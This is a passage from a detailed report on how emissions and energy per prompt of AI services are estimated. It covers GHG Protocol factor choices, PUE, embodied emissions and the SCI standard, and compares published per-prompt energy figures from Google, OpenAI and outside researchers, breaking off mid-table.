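The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol publishes some of the most widely used rules for company emissions accounts. These rules divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own sources, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers its suppliers and customers. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), companies have had to report Scope 2 emissions since 2015 using a location-based factor and, where they have contractual information, a market-based factor as well.

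Google's prompt estimate uses only the market-based factor. The grids that supplied its data centres averaged 345 g/kWh in 2024, and the company subtracted 251 g/kWh for the carbon-free electricity it had bought, leaving 94 g/kWh. Elsworth and colleagues applied this 2024 average, which covers all Google data centres, to the energy use of May 2025.

A location-based factor gives two data centres on the same grid the same emissions per kilowatt-hour, whatever contracts they have signed, so it better describes the electricity the servers draw. Its weakness is that a company gets no credit for paying for a new wind farm unless the farm noticeably lowers the grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour.

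Market-based factors let a company report lower emissions when it buys clean electricity, even from wind farms that would have run anyway. In the GHG Protocol's consultation, some respondents therefore wanted to restrict claims to newer projects. Others replied that the market-based method records what a company buys, so the purchase needs no physical link to the electricity the company uses. The disagreement is partly about purpose, because an accurate record of purchases can still be a bad estimate of the emissions a prompt adds.

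Market-based accounts also have to avoid counting clean electricity twice. On the invented grid, buyers with contracts claim 3 billion kWh at zero emissions. If everyone else used the grid average of 180 g/kWh, the accounts would total 1.26 million tonnes, although the gas plants emitted 1.8 million. The other buyers have to use the residual mix, the average for unclaimed electricity, which is 257 g/kWh here and brings the total to 1.8 million tonnes.

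The choice between a market-based and a location-based factor affects the level of Google's estimate much more than its trend. Elsworth and colleagues report that electricity emissions per median prompt fell 47-fold in a year, because energy per prompt fell 33-fold and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 g/kWh. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 g/kWh, so using it would give a 35-fold reduction. With either factor, most of the reduction comes from using less energy.

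### Average and marginal factors

An average factor divides past emissions among electricity users. If every user of the invented grid multiplies their electricity use by the average factor of 180 g/kWh, the results add up to the 1.8 million tonnes that the gas plants emitted. With the marginal factor of 450 g/kWh, they would add up to 4.5 million tonnes. The average factor is therefore the right choice for an inventory, which records who is responsible for which emissions.

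But the average can be a very poor estimate of how a decision changes emissions. Wind and solar plants usually run whenever they can, so if a company starts a large batch of inference jobs, a gas plant may have to supply all the extra electricity. Emissions then rise by 450 g for each extra kWh, rather than the average of 180 g. At a sunny hour when the grid is discarding surplus solar power, the same jobs might add almost no emissions.

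A marginal factor has to be estimated with a model, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if demand had been different, and nobody can meter the second case. Different models can give different results for which plant would respond. The right factor also depends on how long the change in demand lasts. A short-run marginal factor assumes that the power stations stay the same, which is reasonable for moving a job by a few hours. A data centre that will run for 15 years affects which power stations get built, so a long-run marginal factor suits it better, though that factor depends on forecasts.

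The IEA has developed real-time estimates of both average and marginal emissions, but there is still disagreement about which a company should use in its accounts. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that most respondents who commented on the definition of Scope 2 wanted to keep it as an inventory. Some critics of the proposed market-based rules favoured consequential accounting, which estimates the change in emissions that a decision causes and therefore uses marginal factors. A few of these critics wanted it to replace the market-based method, and others wanted it reported alongside that method.

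The argument for consequential accounting is strongest for investments. A solar farm prevents more emissions on a grid that runs mostly on coal than on one that is already clean, and only a marginal factor captures the difference. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, energy strategists expect such reporting to encourage companies to invest where grids still depend heavily on fossil fuels. A marginal factor is poorly suited to stating the emissions of an average prompt, because it describes the effect of one additional prompt. A provider that applied it to all its prompts would not arrive at its share of the grid's emissions.

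### Yearly and hourly factors

"Hourly" can refer to two calculations. In the location-based one, a company multiplies each hour's electricity use by the grid's average emission factor for that hour. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* uses this calculation for customers' location-based emissions because the mix of generators supplying the grid keeps changing.

For a server with a constant load, hourly and yearly factors give nearly the same annual total. The totals differ when the load follows a daily pattern. Suppose a grid emits 90 g/kWh for the first half of each day and 270 g/kWh for the second, and a chat service uses three quarters of its electricity in the second half. The service's average is 225 g/kWh, so the yearly factor of 180 g/kWh understates its emissions by a fifth.

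The other calculation is hourly matching, which applies to market-based accounts. Current rules let a company count solar electricity generated by day against electricity it uses at night. For example, suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and buys 2,400 MWh of solar electricity generated evenly over ten hours. The totals match, so its market-based factor is zero. Under hourly matching, the purchase would cover only the 1,000 MWh used during those ten hours. The other 1,400 MWh would count at the residual mix factor of 257 g/kWh, raising the data centre's average to 150 g/kWh.

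The GHG Protocol proposed making hourly matching compulsory for large organisations, and most respondents opposed it. Of the 909 who rated the proposal, 22% supported it and 70% gave it low or no support:

| Respondents | Number | Support | Low or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
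| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |

The respondents chose to take part, and many had a financial interest. Companies would have to pay for new data and more expensive contracts, while software providers could sell the tools.

Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching better reflects how grids operate. Opponents worried most that it would discourage companies from buying clean electricity (87%) and that it would be costly to administer and audit (86%). They also doubted that it would make inventories meaningfully more accurate (71%).

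The first two objections concern incentives and cost. They may be good reasons against a compulsory rule, but they don't make solar power generated at noon a more accurate description of the electricity a server uses at midnight. The doubt about accuracy is more fundamental. Some respondents pointed out that nobody can trace electricity through a connected grid at any time scale, so matching contracts more precisely would not show which plant supplied the server.

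### Combustion only or life cycle

A combustion-only factor covers only the gases emitted at the power station. A life-cycle factor adds emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, including methane leaks, and from building the plant. On the invented grid, including these emissions raises the average from 180 to 224 g/kWh.

Combustion factors are easier to check because they follow from the fuel burned. They also fit the division into scopes, which puts the upstream emissions of purchased electricity in Scope 3. But they are zero for wind, solar and nuclear power. Life-cycle factors are better for comparing sources of electricity, but they depend on estimates of gas leakage and of how long each plant will last. A company that uses a life-cycle factor has to leave fuel-supply emissions out of its Scope 3 total, or it will count them twice.

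### One fixed factor for all runs

Many studies multiply every measurement by the same reference factor. The Boettiger Lab, a research group in Berkeley, California, does this on a public dashboard for the language models it runs. It multiplies each machine's GPU power by 198 g/kWh, the 2022 average for the Californian grid. At that rate, a GPU that draws 500 W uses 0.5 kWh in an hour and causes 99 g of emissions.

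A fixed factor keeps differences between grids from distorting a comparison of models. Suppose one study reports that its model emits 0.05 g per answer on a grid of 200 g/kWh, and another reports 0.08 g for its model on a grid of 400 g/kWh. The first model appears cleaner but uses more energy, 0.25 Wh against 0.20 Wh. The second model has the lower emission estimate when the same factor is applied to both, whatever that factor is.

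Applying the same factor to every result makes the emissions comparable, but they then add no information beyond the energy. The order of the results and the ratios between them stay the same, so a study that finds one model best on "both energy and emissions" has made only one finding. Any error in the energy comparison also carries over unchanged to the emissions comparison.

The Boettiger Lab's dashboard compares a small desktop machine that draws 11 W under light traffic with a hypothetical commercial model that would need 5,426 W to serve the same traffic. The ratio is 493 for both power and emissions. But nearly all of the 5,426 W is the idle power of 24 H100 GPUs, which a commercial provider would share among many users. No emission factor can correct for counting all of that idle power against one light workload.

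A fixed factor also hides the effect of location. A system that uses 300 J per answer on a grid that emits 100 g/kWh causes fewer emissions than one that uses 200 J at 400 g/kWh. If studies publish the energy, the factor, its year and its type, readers can recalculate emissions for their own grid.

### Where CodeCarbon gets its factor

CodeCarbon samples power every 15 seconds by default and calculates:

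emissions = sum of (power × time interval × PUE) × emission factor

The factor depends on the machine's location or cloud region. According to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for private servers the software first looks for a national figure from Our World in Data. If there is none, it multiplies each energy source's share of the country's mix by that source's emission factor. If it has neither the national figure nor the mix, it uses a world average of 475 g/kWh.

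CodeCarbon's fallback factor can distort an estimate more than any sensor error. If CodeCarbon lacked data for the location of a server in California, it would use 475 g/kWh instead of 198 and overstate the server's emissions 2.4-fold. The fallback also looks out of date, as it is about 9% above the IEA's estimate of 435 g/kWh for 2025. Even a correct national figure is only approximate in a country with several different grids, so users should record the factor and its source with every result.

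According to the same page, neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes the carbon intensity of its data centres. A factor for one of their cloud regions therefore has to come from data about the surrounding grid, and it can't reflect the companies' own contracts or on-site generators.

### Counting PUE once

PUE is an optional multiplier in CodeCarbon. If a user sets it to 1.45 and later multiplies the resulting emissions by 1.45, the estimate will be 45% too high.

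The same mistake is easy to make with published figures. Google's 0.24 Wh already contains about 0.02 Wh of overhead, since its data centres have an average PUE of 1.09. To estimate the same prompt in a data centre with a PUE of 1.45, one first has to remove Google's overhead:

0.24 Wh ÷ 1.09 × 1.45 = 0.32 Wh

At 640 g/kWh, this gives 0.204 g. Multiplying 0.24 Wh directly by 1.45 gives 0.348 Wh, or 0.223 g at the same factor, because the result includes the overhead of both data centres.

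Applying PUE to incomplete energy readings underestimates the facility's energy use. On the server that Luo and colleagues measured, the GPUs, processors and memory used about 81% of the power. If CodeCarbon counted only these components and applied a PUE of 1.2, it would report about 97% of the server's energy, while the facility's true total would be 120% of the server's energy.

### Emissions from making the hardware

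Manufacturing a server causes emissions before it answers its first request. To include these embodied emissions, one divides them by all the requests that the server will handle during its life:

embodied emissions per request = total embodied emissions / (lifetime × utilisation × requests per second when busy)

Utilisation here means the share of the server's life spent answering requests. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a method for calculating software emissions, illustrates the first step with a device that caused 1,000 kg of emissions and lasts four years. Each hour of its life accounts for about 28 g.

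The invented GPU server from the beginning of this report handles 30 requests at once and takes ten seconds for each, so it completes three per second. If making it also caused 1,000 kg of emissions, each request's share would be:

| Lifetime | Utilisation | Embodied emissions per request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 100% | 0.0026 g |
| 4 years | 50% | 0.0053 g |
| 4 years | 10% | 0.026 g |
| 6 years | 50% | 0.0035 g |

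The electricity for one such request caused about 0.027 g of emissions. Embodied emissions add little to this when the server is busy, but about as much as the electricity does when the server works only a tenth of the time. The four-year lifetime is an example for a generic device, and AI hardware may last longer or become obsolete sooner.

Google adds the embodied emissions of its accelerators, host processors and memory to its direct emissions, then divides the total by the number of prompts to get 0.010 g per prompt. This figure fell by a factor of 36 in the year to May 2025, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. The CLEER Dashboard also counts emissions from building the data centre, so its embodied emissions are not directly comparable with Google's.

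Hardware's share of emissions depends on the electricity factor. The 0.010 g of embodied emissions is about 30% of Google's total with the market-based factor and 11% with the location-based factor. Even with a fixed factor, counting embodied emissions can change which of two systems emits less, because embodied emissions depend on machine time rather than energy.

### The Software Carbon Intensity score

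The Green Software Foundation, an industry association, combines these pieces in one formula, which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 21031:

SCI = (*E* × *I* + *M*) per *R*

- *E* is the energy in kilowatt-hours, including the data centre's overhead.
- *I* is the emission factor of the local grid.
- *M* is the software's share of the embodied emissions.
- *R* is the functional unit, such as one request or one user.

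*M* is the hardware's total embodied emissions multiplied by the share of its lifetime and the share of its capacity that are reserved for the software. *E* likewise covers all the hardware reserved for the software, so a provider cannot improve its score by leaving out idle reserve servers.

The score excludes every market-based measure, including carbon offsets, renewable-energy certificates and power purchase agreements. The only ways to reduce it are to use less energy, less hardware or lower-carbon electricity. For Google's prompt, the location-based factor gives 0.083 g for electricity. Adding the published 0.010 g brings the total to about 0.093 g, three times what Google reported. This total is still incomplete, because the specification covers all infrastructure that contributes significantly. Its examples include training and users' devices, which Google's estimate omits.

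Two SCI scores are comparable only if they use the same kind of factor. The table of contents of ISO's *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) lists a clause headed "Location-based marginal carbon intensity". The Foundation's current text allows an average, a short-run marginal or a long-run marginal factor. On the invented grid, the score for the same software could therefore use a factor of 180 or 450 g/kWh. The specification requires the method to be disclosed with the score, and a company that wants to show an improvement has to calculate the earlier score in the same way.

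An extension called SCI for AI was ratified at the end of 2025. Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes its two scores. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying a model, and the consumer score covers running and monitoring it. The split lets each party see the emissions it can influence, but a customer who looks only at the consumer score will miss the emissions from training.

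The extension allows the token as the functional unit for language models. Scores per token will have the same weaknesses as energy per token. The Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* lists the next steps as publication in early 2026 and submission to ISO in the second quarter.

### The revision of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

The rules for electricity in company emissions accounts will stay unsettled for at least two more years. The GHG Protocol consulted on a revision of its 2015 guidance from October 2025 to January 2026 and received nearly 1,100 responses. Besides hourly matching, it proposed that companies could claim clean electricity only if the grid could plausibly deliver it to them. For location-based accounts, it proposed that companies use the most precise factor available for free from a credible public source. Respondents were divided on that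 rule, partly because more detailed factors are not always more accurate.

In July 2026, the board that oversees the standard asked its technical working group to develop several market-based approaches instead of one. If the final standard keeps more than one, two companies with the same electricity use and contracts could report different market-based emissions, so readers would need to know which approach each company had chosen.

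The GHG Protocol has also changed its timetable, which originally had a second consultation in 2026 and a final standard in 2027. It is now merging its company standards with ISO's, and GHG Protocol (2026) schedules a consultation on the joint draft for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. In November 2026, the GHG Protocol had no consultation on electricity open.

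Some organisations are moving towards hourly accounts without waiting for the new standard. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require large electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks its clean electricity by the hour with time-stamped certificates (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*), but the 94 g/kWh in its prompt estimate is still a yearly average.

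Until the joint standard appears, the GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report more fully to list physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another. For the electricity in Google's median prompt, that would mean publishing 0.083 g of physical emissions and 0.023 g of market-based emissions, with any emissions avoided elsewhere on a separate line.

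## What do estimates for commercial services rest on, and why do they differ?

Estimates for commercial services rest either on the operator's power readings or on an outsider's assumptions about the model, the hardware and the batch size. Recent figures for an ordinary chat prompt are mostly between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They agree less closely than they appear to, because they cover different equipment and answers of different lengths, and two of them are given without a token count. For coding agents, which read far more text than they write, two methods can give estimates that differ more than 20-fold for the same work.

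### Google's measurement, layer by layer

Only the operator can meter a commercial service in use. Elsworth and colleagues at Google did this for the Gemini assistant. They listed every model behind the assistant, including those that classify, rank and route prompts, and identified the machines that ran each one. Each machine has a host tray, which holds processors and main memory, and one or more trays of accelerators, the chips that run the model. The team measured power at the trays' power supplies, so the readings cover whole trays, not just the accelerators.

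For each model, they multiplied the machines' power by the time allocated to that model, added this up over at least a day, and applied the PUE. Dividing by the number of prompts gave an average per prompt. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

| Layer | Energy | Running total | Total relative to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 1 |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh | 1.43 |
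| Idle machines, kept ready for traffic peaks and failures | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh | 1.57 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 1.71 |

The paper gives the last ratio as 1.72. Host equipment contributes most of the increase, while cooling adds little because Google's data centres have a PUE of only 1.09.

The ratio of 1.72 may not hold for other operators. The server that Luo and colleagues measured drew 1.79 times as much power as its GPUs alone, before counting idle machines or cooling. Multiplying a GPU reading by 1.72 therefore gives only a rough estimate of the total.

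Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, to show the result a typical benchmark would have given. It counts only active accelerators, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Including the extra equipment raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.7, and including the less efficient data centres raises it by a further factor of 1.4.

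### What the median hides

Google's median is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of the middle prompt. The team calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the prompt halfway along the ranking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant uses three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
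|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 0.2 Wh |
| Medium | 30% | 0.6 Wh |
| Reasoning | 10% | 4 Wh |

Google's method gives a median of 0.2 Wh, while the mean is 0.7 Wh. The reasoning model uses more than half of the energy but has no effect on the median. If 15% of all prompts move from the small model to the medium one, the median rises to 0.6 Wh, but the mean rises only to 0.76 Wh.

The same effect can also lower the estimate. Elsworth and colleagues attribute most of the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt, a factor of 23, to better models, and they count smaller models among the improvements. Part of the fall could therefore reflect a smaller model moving into the middle of the ranking.

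The argument for reporting the median is that a few prompts, with very many tokens or run on underused machines, take a disproportionate share of the energy. These outliers are said to change a lot over time and pull the mean away from the energy use a typical user causes. The median is therefore a good figure for an ordinary prompt, but estimating the whole service's electricity demand requires the mean, because total energy is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

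Simulations suggest that the mean energy per request is much higher than the median. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) models a population of requests to commercial frontier services and finds a median of 0.297 Wh but a mean of 0.797 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of requests would therefore give only about 37% of the total energy.

Google also did not publish token counts. Without the token count and the model, nobody outside Google can tell whether its figure of 0.24 Wh reflects an efficient service or a small model. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) uses published GPU measurements to estimate the energy of a chat exchange with 928 input and 282 output tokens for three classes of model. Google's figure is 8 times the estimate for a small model,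 2.4 times that for a mid-sized one and 0.65 times that for a frontier model.

Google's team excludes users' devices and the external network from its boundary because the company doesn't control them. It estimates that networking inside the data centre is negligible for text, and it leaves training to later work. These choices are reasonable for a figure about serving, and the paper states them openly. However, Bahi (2026) points out in *TokWatt* that the paper's text and one of its tables give different emissions and water values for the narrower figure, though the energy values are consistent.

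### Altman's figure and later disclosures

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He gave no method, measurement boundary or token count.

We can't tell from the published information whether ChatGPT or Gemini used more energy per prompt. Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT is about 40% higher than Google's median for Gemini, but the published information fits two readings of his number. If he meant the mean, and ChatGPT's requests were spread like those in the simulation above, the median would be about 0.13 Wh. If he meant a typical value for the GPUs alone, applying Google's ratio would raise it to about 0.58 Wh.

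Large providers disclosed little more in 2026. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Llopis-Garcia found that no major provider published energy per token. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers emissions reports, but as of October 2026 none showed AI use by model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but the documents go to regulators, not customers.

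Mistral AI's 2025 life-cycle assessment gives 1.14 g of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer from its Le Chat assistant. This figure isn't directly comparable with Google's 0.24 Wh, because it is for emissions rather than energy and includes more than electricity.

Neuralwatt, a smaller operator, discloses more. *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* draws on 24 hours of energy data from the company's hosting service, and the company also shows estimated energy per request on a live page. The review covers open models, so it is of little use for estimating the energy use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

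### Estimates from throughput, power and answer length

Outsiders can estimate a service's energy by assuming that it runs like a well-managed server with known hardware. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, used this approach. All of them are Microsoft employees. Leaving aside a factor for future improvements, their formula is:

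energy per request = server power × output tokens / tokens per second × PUE

The server has eight H100 GPUs and a maximum power of 10.2 kW, and the team assumed that it typically draws 70% of that, or about 7.1 kW. Throughput comes from NVIDIA's published benchmarks of open models on fully loaded servers. For example, if the server generates 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of server time and uses about 0.26 Wh. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 0.31 Wh.

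Oviedo and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE to reflect how real services vary. Prompts always had 500 tokens, and answers had a median of 300. Across three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The version published in *Joule* in 2026 gives the same median and range as the revised preprint.

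For open models, the estimates agree fairly well with measurements. The formula gives 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B, while the ML.ENERGY Benchmark measured 0.21 Wh. That measurement covers only the GPUs, and adding the energy used by the rest of the server and the building would explain most of the difference.

The team also notes that Google's and Altman's figures fall inside its range. This is weaker support because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom, and neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed its models or token counts. The team assumes that commercial models need as much computation as the three open ones.

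Oviedo and colleagues conclude that some widely cited figures overstate energy by a factor of 4 to 20. One is AI Energy Score's measurement of 1.72 Wh per request for Llama 3.1 70B. They adjust this to 1.01 Wh for 8-bit weights, while their own estimate is 0.09 Wh. AI Energy Score processes one request at a time, so its result is a sound measurement of a lightly used GPU but a poor estimate for a busy commercial service.

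Their estimate for long answers is probably too low. Answers with a median of 5,000 tokens use 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much energy for nearly 17 times as many tokens. Energy per token therefore falls by about a quarter, whereas Chung and colleagues found that it doubled from conversation to long reasoning. The estimate's formula holds throughput constant beyond 4,000 output tokens, although the team acknowledges that throughput often declines on real servers.

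The mean and median differ widely even in this model. The team estimates that a billion ordinary requests a day would use 0.73 GWh, after multiplying by 1.31 to cover networking, spare servers and uneven demand. Without that multiplier, the mean is about 0.56 Wh per request, 1.8 times the median.

An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), started from the amount of arithmetic in an answer instead of measured throughput. It put a typical GPT-4o query at about 0.3 Wh, assuming a model that uses roughly 100 billion parameters per token and an answer of 500 tokens. Both numbers are guesses, and the result is proportional to each. Alex de Vries had estimated about 3 Wh in 2023. Epoch AI attributes the tenfold difference to more efficient models and hardware, and to an excessive token count in the older estimate.

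### EcoLogits: output tokens and active parameters

EcoLogits is an open-source program that developers add to their own software to estimate the impact of each call to a commercial model. It works in four steps:

1. Count the output tokens of the answer.
2. Look up or guess how many parameters the model uses per token, and calculate the GPU energy per token for that number and an assumed batch size.
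3. Estimate the energy of the rest of the server from the length of the request and the hardware that a model of this size would need.
4. Add the data centre's overhead and a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

For a closed model, EcoLogits uses a range of possible parameter counts and reports a minimum and a maximum estimate. The range between them reflects only uncertainty about the model's size, not about batch size or hardware.

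Estimates also depend on the version of the calculator. Elsworth and colleagues report that EcoLogits gave 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a 50-token answer. The lower value is about 130 J per token, while Llopis-Garcia's frontier class averages 1.6 J per token at the GPU. Since November 2025, EcoLogits has based its GPU energy figures on ML.ENERGY measurements of busy servers, so its older estimates are not comparable with newer ones.

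*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits estimates with CodeCarbon readings in 31 runs of four open models. The median ratio of measured to estimated energy was 0.9, but individual ratios ranged from 0.3 to 9.1, so EcoLogits was unreliable for any single run. The comparison could not test the weakest step in EcoLogits, guessing the size of a closed model, because the sizes of all four models were public.

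Ignoring the prompt causes a much larger error. EcoLogits estimates GPU energy from output tokens alone, so a 100-token prompt and a 100,000-token prompt get the same GPU estimate if the answers are equally long. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) applied EcoLogits to a software project in which AI agents made 1,147 calls and processed 477 million tokens, or about 416,000 per call. EcoLogits gave 4.0 kWh, while a second formula that also accounts for prompts and caching gave 125.7 kWh, 31 times as much. The higher figure is also an estimate and relies on guessed sizes for commercial models. But with so much text to process on each call, a method that ignores prompts must give far too low an estimate.

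### From a model's speed to its energy

Some methods estimate energy from how fast a commercial model answers, which anyone can measure. *How Hungry is AI?*, a 2025 study by Jegham and colleagues, is the best-known example. As Llopis-Garcia describes it, the study combines published speeds and delays with a statistical guess at the hardware behind each service, then applies a PUE for the hosting company. Its estimate is 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o query with 100 input and 300 output tokens.

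The method is influential because it needs no data from the provider and covers dozens of models. Of the 134 published estimates in Bahi's TokWatt database, 91 come from this study, including nine of the ten used for the database's typical value of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer. The method's main weakness is that it has to infer the batch size as well as the hardware. If a server handles 64 requests at once but the method assumes eight, the estimate assigns too much of the server's power to each request.

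CLEER, the method behind the dashboard that Sustainable AI Group runs, tries to close this gap with measurements. The group tested more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs that varied the hardware, the batch size and the way the software divided the model among GPUs. To estimate a closed model, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the five measured open models whose performance is most similar.
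2. Use the closed model's published speed and delay to work out the batch size at which it probably runs.
3. Read off the energy per token from the power curves measured on the open models.
4. Multiply by 1.5 for the rest of the server, 1.1 for idle machines and 1.45 for PUE, or about 2.4 in total.

This doesn't work for Gemini, because Google runs it on its own chips and outsiders have no tool for measuring their energy use. Sustainable AI Group instead starts from Google's published accelerator figure and adjusts it for the speed of each Gemini model. CLEER's Gemini estimates therefore aren't an independent check on Google's measurement.

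The group found that the choice of model could change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model used more energy. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model. The dashboard's ranking uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it doesn't reflect how much each one tends to write. In Yang and Armour's measurements, the number of tokens a model wrote mattered about as much as the energy per token.

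CLEER's developers present their estimates as a substitute until providers publish better data. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap he hoped providers who thought the estimates were wrong would "prove it with some actual data."

### Does equal timing mean equal energy?

Krupp and colleagues used response times more directly. They sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to Mistral-Small-2603 through Mistral's API, and ran the same model on their own GPUs. They pinged Mistral's server every second to measure the network delay, which they subtracted. They then fitted a formula for response time to the API results and to the results from each of 15 local set-ups (three sets of GPUs, each with five batch sizes).

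The local set-up whose times differed least from the API's became the "workload equivalent", and its measured energy became the estimate for the API. The best match was two H200s handling one request at a time, with a typical difference of 1.9 seconds. The next best, four H100s with one request, differed by 3.4 seconds. The published formulas for the API and its best match give these times:

| Prompt | Answer | Mistral's API | Two H200s, one request |
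|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 3.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 10,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 14.0 s | 9.0 s |
| 200,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 19.1 s | 17.9 s |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 32.9 s | 34.5 s |

Even the best match is poor for the shorter prompts, where the API took 45 to 55% longer. The match also implies that Mistral reserves two expensive GPUs for each request, which would make little commercial sense.

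The way the comparison handles batches may explain this result. On two H200s, reading one 200,000-token prompt takes about 12 seconds, so reading 16 together should take more than three minutes. Yet the times given by the formula for a batch of 16 typically differ from the API's by only 7.9 seconds. The local times for larger batches therefore appear to be the batch's running time divided by the number of requests, while the API's times are the full wait for a response. Comparing the two would favour a batch size of one whatever batch size Mistral's servers used.

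Even if waiting times were compared correctly, the energy would remain uncertain. On the invented server in the discussion of batching, processing eight requests together instead of one lengthened the wait for each token from 20.1 to 20.8 milliseconds but cut the energy per token from 5.08 to 0.71 J. Two servers can therefore differ sevenfold in energy but only 3% in speed, a difference that network delays could easily hide. The same problem affects CLEER when it is used to infer batch size from the speed of a lightly loaded model. The estimate becomes more reliable with larger batches because speed changes more and energy changes less.

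Differences in hardware also complicate the estimates. In earlier tests by the same group, an A100 and an H200 used nearly the same energy per token, although the H200 was much faster.

The relative error from a wrong batch size shrinks as prompts get longer. The energy formula for two H200s gives 0.45 Wh for a 10,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer, and 5.90 Wh for a 200,000-token prompt. If Mistral's larger batches cut the fixed overhead and the base energy of output tokens to a tenth, but left the energy for reading the prompt and its cache unchanged, the estimates would fall to about 0.12 and 5.58 Wh. The original estimate would then be 3.6 times too high for the short prompt but only about 6% too high for the long one. Matching by time is therefore most useful for the long prompts that EcoLogits handles badly, provided that Mistral's GPUs resemble the local ones.

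### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Published | Energy per request | Request | Equipment counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.3 Wh | 500 output tokens | Server and facility | Arithmetic needed by an assumed model |
| *How Hungry is AI?*, GPT-4o | 2025 | 0.42 Wh | 100 input, 300 output | Server and facility | API speed and inferred hardware |
| Altman, ChatGPT | June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | "Average" query | Not stated | Not stated |
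| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt, length not stated | Server, idle machines and facility | Operator's power readings |
| The same, narrow version | August 2025 | 0.10 Wh | Median text prompt, length not stated | Active accelerators at the most efficient sites | Operator's power readings |
| Oviedo and colleagues, large models | 2025 and 2026 | 0.31 Wh | 500 input, median 300 output | Server and facility | Benchmark throughput and assumed power |
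| Llopis-Garcia, frontier class | 2026 | 0.37 Wh | 928 input, 282 output | Server, idle machines and facility | GPU measurements of open models |
| Krupp and colleagues, Mistral-Small-2603 | November 2026 | 0.45–5.90 Wh | 10,000–200,000 input, 500 output | GPUs | API timing matched to local GPUs |

The measurement boundary and the choice of sites explain the gap between Google's two figures, but the boundary explains little of the wider disagreement. Bahi converted published estimates to one boundary, the server plus the facility's overhead, by multiplying GPU-only figures by 1.72 and server-only figures by 1.13. Of the 132 estimates, 110 needed no change. Published figures for a single chat answer differ about 100-fold, far more than those factors could produce. Model size matters more: among open models that researchers have measured, the smallest figure for one response is about 0.03 Wh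 and the largest about 1.9 Wh.

Five estimates for the default models of large chat services agree within a factor of 1.8, according to Bahi. This agreement is partly a coincidence of the answer lengths assumed. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, assuming 500 output tokens, while *How Hungry is AI?* estimated 0.42 Wh, assuming 300. Per output token, the estimates are 2.2 J and 5.0 J, which differ by a factor of 2.3.

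Several estimates also share inputs. CLEER and Llopis-Garcia both take their allowance for idle machines from Google, and EcoLogits and Llopis-Garcia both use the ML.ENERGY measurements. If one of these sources is wrong, the estimates that use it will be wrong in the same direction and will still agree.

The disagreement grows with the length of the prompt. Llopis-Garcia compared the paper's results with default values that Bistline and colleagues proposed in 2026, which start from Google's 0.24 Wh and an assumed length of about 500 tokens:

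| Request | Bistline and colleagues | Llopis-Garcia, mid-sized model | Llopis-Garcia, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
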